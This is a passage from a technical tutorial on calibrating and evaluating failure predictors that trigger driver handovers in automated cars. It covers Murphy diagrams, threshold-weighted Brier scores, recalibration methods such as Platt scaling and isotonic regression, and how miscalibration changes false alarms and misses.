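| 20% | 0.0160 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0070 |

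The curves cross at a threshold of about 3%. The area under each curve is the predictor's Brier score, so the wide range of thresholds above 3% affects the score more than the narrow range that matters for the handover. For rare failures, a logarithmic threshold axis makes the narrow range readable, but the area under each plotted curve no longer equals the Brier score.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, introduced the Murphy diagram under that name and showed when the ranking of two predictors doesn't depend on the choice of proper score. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is, up to technical conditions, a weighted average of elementary scores. If one predictor's curve is never above another's, it is at least as good under every proper score and for every ratio of costs. If the curves cross, which predictor is better depends on the costs.

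Loveday and colleagues studied thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters adjusted an automated system's output by hand. For the next day's storms, the adjustments improved the Brier score but made the forecasts worse for decision thresholds between 22% and 29%. The forecasters had often capped the probabilities just below 30% to match a separate storm outlook, so users with a threshold slightly under the cap acted too often. An engineer who caps or rounds a failure predictor's outputs could create the same problem near the handover threshold.

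### Threshold-weighted scores

An engineer who knows roughly which thresholds are plausible can average the elementary score over those alone. If a failure costs between 125 and 500 times as much as a handover, and four handovers in five succeed, the threshold lies between 0.25% and 1%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give a short way to compute such an average:

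1. Raise every prediction below 0.25% to 0.25%, and lower every prediction above 1% to 1%.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the altered predictions.
3. Subtract the Brier score that a perfect predictor would have after the same alteration.
4. Divide by the width of the range, 0.0075.

The result is the average height of the Murphy curve between 0.25% and 1%. It is 0.0045 for the example predictor and 0.0103 for the spray predictor, which reverses the order of their ordinary Brier scores.

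Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen when a woman's risk exceeds a threshold, which recommendations put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers tested four models, one of which they had modified to focus on a 2% threshold. The modified model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but its threshold-weighted Brier score between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs.

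The threshold-weighted score is proper but not strictly proper. Predictions of 2% and 80% both become 1%, so the score doesn't reward a predictor for telling these risks apart. This is harmless while the threshold stays in the chosen range. If a company later hands control to remote operators and raises the threshold to 5%, it needs to compare the predictors again. As with bin edges, engineers should fix the range before they see the results.

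### What to report

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing a reliability diagram, a ROC curve and a Murphy diagram together. The Murphy diagram shows which predictor has the lower average loss at each threshold, but not why. If a predictor does badly at thresholds near 0.5%, the reliability diagram shows whether its probabilities there are too high or too low, and the ROC curve shows whether it ranks the windows well enough for a correction to help.

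The area under the ROC curve is a poor substitute for the Murphy diagram. Flores and colleagues explain that, for calibrated predictors, this area weights thresholds by how often the predictor outputs each value. The weights therefore differ between the example predictor and the spray predictor, and they do not depend on the cost of a miss or a handover. The areas for these two predictors, about 0.90 and 0.70 respectively, happen to agree with the costs at 0.5%.

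A report on a failure predictor should include, alongside the diagrams, a threshold-weighted score and the ordinary Brier skill for comparison, each with an uncertainty interval calculated by resampling whole drives. A single failure can make these intervals wide. If the example predictor's five misses all precede the same failure, that failure accounts for 995 of its 3,800 units of cost.

To compare two predictors, the analyst should score both on the same resampled drives and calculate an interval for the difference. Heavy rain on one drive may raise both scores, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference. Loveday and colleagues also calculated intervals for differences between forecasts, using a method that allows for correlation over time. If the interval includes zero, the analyst can't tell from the test which predictor is better at the thresholds in use, even if their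 average scores are far apart.

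## Recalibrating a failure predictor

The newer version of the example predictor underestimates risks below 2% and overestimates those above 10%. An engineer can correct this without retraining the predictor by recalibrating it, which means using held-out drives to fit a function that converts each output into a more accurate probability.

The function receives only the predictor's output, not the camera images, so it can't separate two windows with the same output. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that recalibration therefore can't improve discrimination. It can make discrimination worse by merging different outputs into one. In the extreme case, it replaces every output with the base rate, giving the constant predictor described earlier. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and judged each by how much it lowered the Brier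 score, because a lower ECE can hide a loss of discrimination.

### Adjusting the log odds

The simplest methods use the log odds of a predicted probability p, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log odds back into a probability.

| Method | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(L(p)/T) | T |
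| Logistic (Platt) scaling on log odds | σ(a L(p) + b) | a, b |
| Logistic scaling on raw probabilities | σ(a p + b) | a, b |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | a, b, c |

For each method, the engineer chooses the numbers that give the lowest logarithmic score on the recalibration data. Here are the results for the newer predictor, treating each window as if it had the mean prediction of its bin:

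| Original prediction | Observed frequency | Temperature | Logistic, log odds | Logistic, raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.56% |
| 0.25% | 0.80% | 0.43% | 0.61% | 0.59% |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.66% |
| 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 22% | 12.4% | 13.4% |

Temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged and moves the others towards 50% or away from it. The best fit here is T = 1.10, which raises every prediction in the table, including the 20% that was already too high. The 0.25% predictions rise only to 0.43%, so the car still requests no handover in those windows.

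Logistic scaling on log odds can also shift all the predictions up or down. With a = 0.68 and b = −1.01, it raises the low predictions and lowers the high ones, so the windows originally predicted at 0.25% now trigger a handover. For this one decision, the engineer could equally keep the original outputs and lower the threshold from 0.5% to 0.19%.

Logistic scaling works poorly for rare failures when it is applied to raw probabilities. John Platt designed it in 1999 for a type of classifier whose scores can be any number, but the software library scikit-learn applies it directly to probabilities. On that scale, 0.03% and 0.25% differ by only 0.0022, so the formula maps both to almost 0.6%. Every prediction in the table is then above 0.5%, and the car requests a handover in every window.

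Beta calibration adjusts the two ends of the scale separately, and is the same as logistic scaling on log odds when its parameters a and b are equal. For predictions below 10%, ln(1 − p) is between −0.11 and 0, so the extra parameter usually makes little difference near a threshold of 0.5%. The extra parameter is more useful if the predictor also outputs values near 100%.

None of these functions can correct an error that differs between scenes for which the predictor gives the same output, as in the earlier example of car parks and fast roads. The engineer has to fit a separate function for each type of scene, which requires enough failures from each type.

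### Correcting for rebalanced training data

Because failures are rare, engineers often train a predictor on equal numbers of failing and safe windows, as Kuhn did. A predictor calibrated on such data greatly overestimates the risk on the road, but the engineer can correct the odds the same way as for a new fleet.

Suppose that the training data include every failing window and a random share π of the safe ones. Among windows with a true failure probability p, the ratio of failing to safe is p/(1 − p) on the road. In the training data it is 1/π times as high. If the predictor's output q matches the training data, then

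p/(1 − p) = π × q/(1 − q).

With a base rate of r, the classes are equal when π = r/(1 − r). For r = 0.001, π is 1/999. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the true odds are 9/999 and the true failure probability is about 0.9%. A threshold of 0.005 on the true probability has odds of 1/199. Multiplying by 999 gives odds of 5.02, so the equivalent threshold on the output is about 0.83. An engineer who applied 0.005 directly to the output would request a handover whenever the true risk exceeded about 0.0005%.

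With this correction, Kuhn's threshold of 0.45 would correspond to a failure probability of about 0.8%, if his predictor was calibrated on its training data and 1% of sequences on the road ended in failure.

In log odds, the correction adds ln π, which is −6.9 in the example. Logistic scaling on log odds can learn this shift from data. Temperature scaling can't, because it leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged when it should become 0.001. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that logistic scaling on raw probabilities can't make the correction either, even for a model that fits its rebalanced data perfectly. Scaling raw probabilities this way is right only for a model that squeezes its outputs towards 50% in a particular S-shaped pattern.

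The formula assumes that the safe windows in the training data are a random sample. If an engineer deliberately keeps the difficult ones, π differs from scene to scene and no single correction is right. The formula also assumes that the predictor is calibrated on its training data. Phelps and colleagues simulated an overconfident model, whose outputs were too close to 0 and 1, for events with a base rate of 0.22%. After the formula's correction, the typical error was still 0.88 percentage points, four times the base rate.

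The formula also fails when the extra training examples are artificial. SMOTE, a common technique, creates artificial failure examples by interpolating between real ones, which changes what failures look like as well as how many there are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested SMOTE on five datasets with two types of model. SMOTE raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.061, and logistic scaling on held-out data then lowered it to 0.021.

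When Liu discarded safe examples to balance the classes, the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 safe cases for every positive one. Liu attributes the increase to having only about 50 training examples, because another training set of that size gave nearly the same error. But that set was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of balancing. A model that learned only the class ratio from balanced data would output about 50% for every case, giving an ECE of 0.49.

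The recalibration data should have the same failure rate as driving on the road. If an engineer balances this data too, the recalibrated probabilities will be correct only for balanced data and will need the same correction again.

### Binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning replaces each output with the observed failure frequency in its bin. With the five bins used earlier, every output between 0.1% and 0.5% becomes 0.80%. This can correct an error of any shape, including one where failures become less frequent as predictions rise. But the result depends on the bin edges, and the predictor can no longer rank windows within a bin. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) reduces the dependence on the edges by averaging the results from many sets of equal-count bins, giving more weight to the sets that fit the data better.

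Isotonic regression corrects the outputs with a non-decreasing step function fitted by the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, so all the windows on one step get the same probability. Suppose a step near the threshold covers 2,000 of the 10,000 windows and contains nine failures. Each of these windows gets a probability of 0.45%, and the car requests a handover in none of them. Chance alone often changes a count of nine by two or three, and with two more failures, each window would get 0.55% and the car would request a handover in all 2,000.

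The same step makes the alarm rate hard to adjust. Lowering the threshold from 0.5% to 0.46% adds no requests, but lowering it to 0.44% adds 2,000. On the road, a tiny change in the output can move a window to the next step, where the probability might be 1.2%.

If the lowest step contains no failures, isotonic regression gives its windows a probability of exactly zero. Multiplying the odds to adjust for a new base rate then leaves that probability at zero. Setting a minimum probability, as for the logarithmic score, avoids this.

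Several variants of isotonic regression smooth its stepped curve. Centred isotonic regression joins the steps with sloping lines, and had better Brier scores than the ordinary method in experiments by Berta and colleagues. An ensemble of near-isotonic regressions (ENIR) averages many curves that can each fall slightly, at a penalty. Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each new window, once with the window labelled as a failure and once with it labelled as safe, and combines the two results.

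Berta and colleagues got the best average results on yes-or-no outcomes from logistic scaling on log odds, beta calibration, and logistic scaling with an added squared term. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. On one large group of datasets, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities. The Brier score gives little weight to thresholds around 0.5%, so the ranking could differ for handovers.

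Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five methods with 21 types of classifier and also used the logarithmic score:

| Method | Average change in logarithmic score | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% |
| Logistic scaling | −9.8% | 50% |

In Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiments, isotonic regression slightly worsened the average score. For some of the strongest classifiers, the original probabilities were usually better than the recalibrated ones. Part of the loss may come from the smaller training set, since they took the recalibration data out of it.

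### How many failures each method needs

A recalibration method with fewer parameters needs fewer failures to fit them. If the predictor's only error is a shift in the log odds, the standard error of the estimated shift is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of separate failures. With 100 failures, the engineer knows the corrected odds to within about 20%.

Logistic scaling also estimates a slope, which makes it less precise for predictions far from most of the failures. In the example with 100 failures, it raises a prediction from 0.25% to 0.61%, with a 95% interval of about 0.45% to 0.82%. Histogram binning gives 0.80%, with a wider interval of 0.49% to 1.3%, because it uses only the 16 failures in that bin, while logistic scaling uses all 100. However, the logistic interval is valid only if the points lie close to a straight line in log odds. To estimate the failure rate in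 each of ten bins to within 20%, an engineer would need about 1,000 failures, spread evenly across the bins.

Phelps and colleagues measured these effects in simulations where they knew every true probability. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, for events with a base rate of 0.22%. Their recalibration sets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 cases contained about 220 and 2,200 events. Before recalibration, both models overestimate the probabilities because they were trained on balanced data.

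| Method | Otherwise perfect model, 220 events | Same, 2,200 events | Overconfident model, 220 events | Same, 2,200 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate formula | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Logistic, log odds | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Smooth curve, log odds | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Logistic, raw probabilities | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.086 |

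With 220 events, isotonic regression has a typical error of more than a third of the base rate, and logistic scaling on log odds is clearly better for both models. At 2,200 events, the smooth curve, which lets the log odds bend, becomes slightly better for the overconfident model. Across all the base rates Phelps and colleagues tried with that model, isotonic regression was more accurate than logistic scaling only in runs with about 11,000 events or more. Kuhn's test drives produced less than a quarter that many, so few companies are likely to have enough events for isotonic regression.

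### Results for two simulated systems and a physical car

Mao and colleagues tested recalibration on their simulated racing car, pole-balancing cart and small physical car. For each system, they used four sets of data, one each for training, recalibration, error bounds and testing. The racing car had 240,000 training examples and 60,000 in each of the other sets, while the cart had 90,000 in each set. The physical car's four sets came from a much smaller collection of images.

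Mao and colleagues trained eight predictors for each system. Four classified the future as safe or unsafe directly from recent images. The other four, which they call composite, first forecast the future scene and then classified the forecast. The researchers then tried seven recalibration methods: temperature scaling, logistic scaling, beta calibration, histogram binning, isotonic regression, ENIR and BBQ. They kept the one with the lowest ECE, which was isotonic regression for the racing car and ENIR for the other two systems.

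These are the averages over the eight predictors, calculated from their results:

| System | Horizon (frames) | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.083 |
| | 120 | 0.139 | 0.008 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| | 180 | 0.196 | 0.015 | 0.268 | 0.148 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.174 | 0.028 |
| | 20 | 0.226 | 0.020 | 0.298 | 0.035 |
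| | 30 | 0.388 | 0.029 | 0.317 | 0.101 |
| Physical car | 30 | 0.106 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| | 60 | 0.172 | 0.091 | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| | 90 | 0.254 | 0.121 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Recalibration removed about nine-tenths of the calibration error in the two simulated systems but only about half for the physical car, perhaps because the car had far less data. For the simulated racing car at 60 frames, the ECE of a convolutional network (CNN), a standard image classifier, fell from 0.0715 to 0.0079. For the physical car at 90 frames, the ECE of a recurrent network (LSTM) fell only from 0.3336 to 0.2075. The LSTM's probabilities were still wrong by about 21 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.5% would be meaningless.

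The ECE rose in only one of the 72 comparisons, from 0.0026 to 0.0032. The Brier score rose in one other, from 0.0126 to 0.0235, although the ECE fell from 0.1019 to 0.0164. This comparison used a Transformer (another type of sequence network) for the racing car at 60 frames. A loss of discrimination could explain this result, for example if recalibration merged many different outputs into one. An engineer who chose the method by ECE alone would miss such a loss. They would also favour isotonic regression if they compared methods on the data used to fit them, because the steps of isotonic regression match the observed frequencies in that data exactly.

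The Brier scores may contain mistakes. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE for the same predictions, but several of the published scores are. For the cart at 30 frames, the CNN has an ECE of 0.7393 before recalibration, so its Brier score should be at least 0.547, but the reported score is 0.1895.

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin first reported the racing-car CNN's calibration errors in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023). The errors averaged 0.0715 ± 0.0973 before recalibration and 0.0079 ± 0.0099 after, with standard deviations larger than the averages. In that earlier version, they resampled both the training and test data to equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The 2025 version mentions resampling only the training data. If the test data were balanced, an ECE of 0.0079 doesn't show that the probabilities would match failure frequencies at a natural base rate.

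Mao and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so the false-positive rates they report are miss rates. For the racing car, the CNN missed 27% of unsafe cases at 60 frames and 54% at 180 frames. A composite predictor with an LSTM missed 17% and 35%, respectively. These rates come from choosing outright between "safe" and "unsafe". A handover threshold of 0.5% would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

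### A bound on the remaining error

Mao and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the calibration error after recalibration, using conformal prediction, which derives error bounds by ranking errors in held-out data. Their procedure is:

1. Sort the validation examples by predicted probability and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw N examples at random from one bin, with replacement, and calculate the difference between their mean prediction and the share that were safe.
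3. Repeat this M times and rank the differences by size.
4. For 95% confidence, take the difference at position 0.95(M + 1), rounded up, as the bound for that bin.

The difference will be within the bound at least 95% of the time for another random draw of N examples from the same bin. The guarantee covers the average of many predictions, not a single window. It also applies only to draws from this validation set's bins, so it doesn't cover the chance that the validation set itself was unusual. An engineer could narrow the bound by choosing a larger N, without collecting new data.

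On the test data, the bounds contained the true error 96% of the time for the two simulated systems and 99% for the physical car. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the physical car. With an error of up to 0.041, a predicted failure probability of 0.5% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0% to 4.6%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to request a handover at a threshold of 0.5%. Bins with very low predicted risk may have tighter bounds than average, but an engineer would have to check them separately.

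### Adapting the classifier to distorted images

A composite predictor has an additional source of error, because its classifier learned from clear images but its forecast images are often blurred or distorted. Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the classifier for each new image, without labels. They average the classifier's outputs over several altered copies of the image, such as rotated copies or copies with different contrast, and then change the classifier slightly to make this average more confident.

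They tested the method on 500 distorted images per system:

| System | F1 score before | F1 score after | Unsafe cases missed before | Unsafe cases missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 63.9 | 81.7 | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 67.2 | 76.5 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Physical car | 93.0 | 94.1 | 18.3% | 9.2% |

On normal images, the F1 score fell slightly, from 99.6 to 97.1 for the racing car and by less for the others. The large drop in misses for the racing car is encouraging, but these tests measured classification, not calibration. Making the outputs more confident may push the probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A recalibration function fitted to the original classifier may also be wrong for the adapted classifier, so engineers should fit and test the function with the adaptation switched on.

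### Choosing a method and checking it

For a handover threshold near 0.5%, a reasonable order of work is:

1. Set aside whole drives for recalibration and others for the final test, both with the normal mix of roads and weather. This has a cost, because the predictor can't train on the failures in those drives.
2. If the training data were rebalanced by random sampling, apply the base-rate formula.
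3. Plot the recalibration data in log odds. If the points run parallel to the diagonal, fit only a shift. If they follow a sloping line, use logistic scaling on log odds. Consider a smooth curve only if the points clearly bend and there are a few thousand separate failures.
4. Compare these candidates with the uncorrected outputs. Fit each on four-fifths of the recalibration drives, score it on the rest, and rotate until every drive has served as test data. Use the threshold-weighted score from the previous section and check that the ordinary Brier score hasn't become much worse.
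5. If the differences are within the uncertainty from resampling drives, choose the method with the fewest numbers to fit.
6. Refit that method on all the recalibration drives, fix the predictor, the function and the threshold, and run them once on the test drives.

In the final test, the engineer should compare expected and observed failures just below and just above the threshold, and count the handover requests. If the result is poor and the engineer changes the method, the next test needs new drives, because the old ones influenced the choice of method.

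This test may need to be much larger than the recalibration set. In the example, logistic scaling gave 2,000 windows a failure probability of 0.61%, so about 12 failures should occur in a similar group of new windows. About ten would occur if the true risk were at the 0.5% threshold, and 2,000 windows are too few to distinguish the two rates. An engineer would need about 19,000 independent windows in this group, with nearly 120 failures, to distinguish them with 95% confidence.

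## How miscalibration changes false alarms and misses

A recalibrated predictor is still slightly wrong because the engineer has only a limited number of failures to fit the correction to. If its outputs rank the windows correctly by risk, the remaining error has the same effect as a badly chosen threshold, and moving the threshold removes that effect. Moving the threshold removes only part of the effect, or none of it, when the outputs rank some windows in the wrong order.

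### The effective threshold

A reliability diagram plots c(q), the failure frequency among windows with an output of q, against q. When c rises with q, the windows with outputs above the threshold t are exactly those with a failure frequency above c(t). The car therefore makes the same handover requests as it would if each output q were replaced by its calibrated value c(q) and the threshold were c(t), called the effective threshold.

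For errors that logistic scaling on log odds can correct, c(q) = σ(a L(q) + b), so

effective threshold = σ(a L(t) + b).

If a = 1, the error is a pure shift, and all the predicted odds are wrong by the same factor. A threshold of 0.5% has odds of 1/199. If the predicted odds are three times too high, the effective threshold has odds of 1/597, or a probability of 0.17%. If they are three times too low, the effective threshold is 1.5%. Under the cost rule, 0.17% would be the right threshold if averting a failure saved as much as 598 handovers cost, and 1.5% would be right if it saved as much as 67 cost. The real figure is 200, so the miscalibration has the same effect as setting the threshold with the wrong costs.

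The newer version of the example predictor needed a = 0.68 and b = −1.01. With the threshold set at 0.5%, its effective threshold was about 1%, so it requested no handover in windows that failed 0.8% of the time.

An engineer who knows c can either recalibrate the outputs or move the threshold to the output at which c equals 0.5%. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that each method removes all the loss from miscalibration, provided c never falls as the output rises. They also point out that moving the threshold saves no work, because both methods require an estimate of c.

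### Odds three times too high or too low

The earlier example had a base rate of 1%, above the threshold of 0.5%. Failures on real roads should be rarer, so here is a log of 100,000 ten-second windows, or 278 hours of driving, with 90 expected failures and a base rate of 0.09%:

| True risk | Windows | Failures | Prediction, odds 3 times too high | Prediction, odds 3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
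| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 0.2% | 8,000 | 16 | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 2.9% | 0.34% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 56% | 12.5% |

As before, each handover counts as a loss of 1 and each failure caught in time as an average gain of 200, so the threshold is 0.5%. The net value is 200 times the number of failures caught in time, minus the number of handover requests.

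| | Too high | Calibrated | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Requests per hour | 36 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Failures caught | 81 | 65 | 50 |
| Misses | 9 | 25 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,919 | 1,935 | 450 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Net value | 6,200 | 11,000 | 9,500 |
| ECE (percentage points) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |

Each loss comes from a single group of windows. When the odds are too high, the car also requests a handover in the 8,000 windows with a risk of 0.2%. Each of these requests adds a loss of 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.4, so together they add 4,800. When the odds are too low, the car doesn't request a handover in the 1,500 windows with a risk of 1%. Each request there would have added a loss of 1 and prevented an average loss of 2, so leaving them out adds 1,500. In the general formula given by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, an error adds loss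 only in windows where it changes the decision. The added loss per window is the loss prevented by catching a failure, here 200, times the distance between c and the correct threshold.

The largest prediction errors do no harm because they don't change the car's decision. Windows with a 30% risk get a prediction of 56%, but the car requests a handover at either value. The loss depends on how many windows have a risk between the correct threshold and the effective one. If this log had no windows with risks between 0.17% and 1.5%, an error of a factor of three in either direction would not change any handover decisions.

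This predictor makes five times as many handover requests as it should and loses 44% of the available value, even though its ECE is only 0.14 points. The recalibrated racing-car network's ECE was more than five times as large.

The net values assume that drivers answer every request. If the share they answer instead equals the precision, as it did for most students in the 1995 alarm experiment, and ignored requests subtract nothing from the net value, the three values become roughly 50, 360 and 950. The predictor with odds that are too low then has the highest value, because drivers like these need a threshold above 0.5% and underestimating the odds effectively raises it. With real drivers, overestimating the risk is probably more damaging than the first set of figures suggests.

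### Predictions too far from the base rate or too close to it

If a differs from 1, the predictions are too spread out or too close together. They are correct at one point, where the reliability curve crosses the diagonal. If that point is m, then

L(effective threshold) = L(m) + a (L(t) − L(m)).

When the predictions are too spread out, a is below 1 and the effective threshold lies between m and t. When they are too close together, a is above 1 and the effective threshold lies beyond t, further from m.

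Suppose first that the predictions are correct at the base rate of 0.09%, which is below the threshold. If each prediction's distance from the base rate triples in log odds, a window with a true risk of 0.2% gets a prediction of 0.98%, and the car requests a handover. If the distance shrinks to a third, even a window with a 5% risk gets a prediction of 0.35%, and the car makes no request. So when the threshold is above the base rate, predictions too far from the base rate cause more alarms, and predictions too close to it cause fewer.

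This rule fails if the predictions are correct somewhere other than the base rate. Here are the results for the same log, where a calibrated predictor makes 2,000 requests:

| Where the predictions are correct | Effective threshold, spread tripled | Requests | Effective threshold, spread cut to a third | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the base rate, 0.09% | 0.16% | 10,000 | 13.5% | 100 |
| Wherever makes the average prediction 0.09% | 3.9% | 500 | 3.2% | 500 |
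| At 50% | 14.6% | 100 | Almost 0% | 100,000 |

In the middle row, the predictions add up to the right total number of failures. With the spread tripled, the 100 riskiest windows get predictions of 86%, which add up to 86 of the 90 failures. The other predictions must therefore be far too low, and the crossing point moves up to about 10%. The threshold of 0.5% is now below the crossing point, so the same kind of error reduces the number of requests instead of raising it.

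In the bottom row, tripling the spread makes the outputs too extreme at both ends, like those of the racing-car network described earlier. Mao and colleagues call this pattern common among uncalibrated predictors. Engineers often describe such outputs as overconfident, but overconfident outputs can lead a car to make either too many requests or too few. It will make too many if the failure frequency at an output of 0.5% is below 0.5%, and too few if it is above.

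### When a predictor is worse than none

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, studied when a miscalibrated medical model does more harm than having no model. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, with event rates of 1%, 20% or 70%, and calculated each patient's true risk. They then shifted or stretched the log odds of these risks, which left the ranking of patients unchanged, and compared the net benefit of using the resulting predictions with that of treating everyone and treating no one.

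Every kind of miscalibration reduced net benefit, but only some could make the model harmful:

| Error | Threshold below the event rate | Threshold above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high | Less benefit | Can be worse than treating no one |
| Risks too low | Can be worse than treating everyone | Less benefit |
| Too spread out | Can be worse than treating everyone | Can be worse than treating no one |
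| Too close together | Less benefit | Less benefit |

The car with a threshold of 0.5% and a base rate of 0.09% belongs in the right-hand column. If its predictions are too low but in the right order, the effective threshold rises, so the car makes requests only in windows where the risk is above 0.5% and a request is worth making. At worst it makes no requests, and the net value is zero.

Overestimates can make the net value negative. If the odds are more than about 50 times too high, the car requests a handover in all 100,000 windows, for a net value of −82,000. Omitting the base-rate correction can easily cause an error this large. Without the correction, a predictor trained on equal numbers of failing and safe windows gives odds about 1,100 times too high for this log.

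The row for predictions that are too spread out needs careful reading when failures are rare. In the simulations with an event rate of 20%, the point where predictions were correct was close to the event rate, at 28% for the most extreme spread. In the driving log, that point can be 100 times the base rate. At thresholds between the base rate and that point, risks are underestimated, which reduces the predictor's benefit but can't make it worse than never requesting a handover.

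Van Calster and Vickers also found that miscalibration was less harmful when the model discriminated well and when the threshold was close to the event rate. Better discrimination helps because it moves predicted risks away from the threshold, so fewer decisions depend on their exact values.

Van Calster and Vickers give a real example from testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers fitted a model to predict benign tissue using 150 patients in Norway, where 52% had it, and tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, where 27% did. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were too spread out, with a calibration slope of 0.53. Using the model was worse than classifying every patient as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying none as positive between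 65% and 90%. Recalibrating the model removed the harm in both ranges, but this result is probably a little optimistic because they fitted the correction to the same Indiana patients.

In another of their examples, a version of the Framingham heart-risk score overestimated ten-year risk for British patients. Among these patients, 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed heart disease. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, doctors would have done better to treat no one than to follow the score.

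### Precision and calibration terms

Hoessly splits net benefit in a way that shows where such harm comes from. If the car requests a handover in a share s of the windows, then

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (precision − t).

Let p̄ be the mean prediction in those windows. Adding and subtracting p̄ gives

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × [(p̄ − t) + (precision − p̄)].

The first part, which Hoessly calls the enrichment term, is the benefit the requests would have if their predictions were correct. The second is the calibration term, a correction for the difference between those predictions and what happened. To convert net benefit into units of one handover for the whole log, the engineer multiplies it by 100,000 × (1 − t)/t:

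| | Mean prediction among requests | Precision | Enrichment term | Calibration term | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 2.0% | 0.8% | 30,500 | −24,300 | 6,200 |
| Calibrated | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Too low | 3.9% | 10% | 3,400 | 6,100 | 9,500 |

In the first row, an engineer who took the outputs literally would get a value of 30,500, almost five times the real one.

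However, the calibration term doesn't measure the loss from miscalibration. For the predictor whose odds are too low, the term is a gain of 6,100, although the error causes a loss of 1,500 compared with a calibrated predictor. The term covers only the requests the car made, which turned out better than predicted, and leaves out the 1,500 windows when the car should have made one. To find those windows, the engineer has to check the failure frequency just below the threshold.

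### Errors in the ranking

Suppose a predictor is correct except in light rain, where it outputs 2% instead of the true 0.2%, and all 8,000 windows with a 0.2% risk are in light rain. The car requests a handover in all of them, as it did when the odds were three times too high. Raising the threshold above 2% removes these requests, but it also removes those in the 1,500 windows with a 1% risk, which the predictor now ranks below the rainy ones. The net value rises from 6,200 to 9,500, the highest that any single threshold can achieve with this predictor.

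Histogram binning can still repair this error by replacing 2% with 0.2%, which would restore the full 11,000. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the predictions, so it would average the rainy windows with the 1% windows, give both a probability of 0.33%, and reach only 9,500.

Now suppose that the predictor can't distinguish the 0.2% windows from the 1% windows at all, perhaps because the camera doesn't show what makes the second group dangerous. It outputs 0.33% for all 9,500 of them, which is their correct average. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and it makes the same 500 requests as the one with odds three times too low. The difference is in what an engineer can do about it:

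| Predictor | Requests | Net value | Best value with a new threshold | Best value with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds 3 times too high | 10,000 | 6,200 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Odds 3 times too low | 500 | 9,500 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Light rain scored at 2% | 10,000 | 6,200 | 9,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.2% and 1% windows merged | 500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the error in the last row grouping loss. They measure it as the variance of the true risks among windows with the same output, and prove upper and lower bounds on the value lost as a result. The amount lost depends on which side of the threshold the true risks lie, so the same variance can cause no loss or a large one. At a threshold of 0.5%, the lower bound is too weak to be useful. For the merged windows, it is only about 5 units, while the true loss is 1,500.

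A reliability diagram can't reveal grouping loss, because the average in each bin is correct. An engineer can look for it by splitting the windows in a bin by road type, weather or speed and comparing the groups' failure frequencies. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate it in a similar way. If the frequencies lie on both sides of the threshold, the predictor needs more information or more training.

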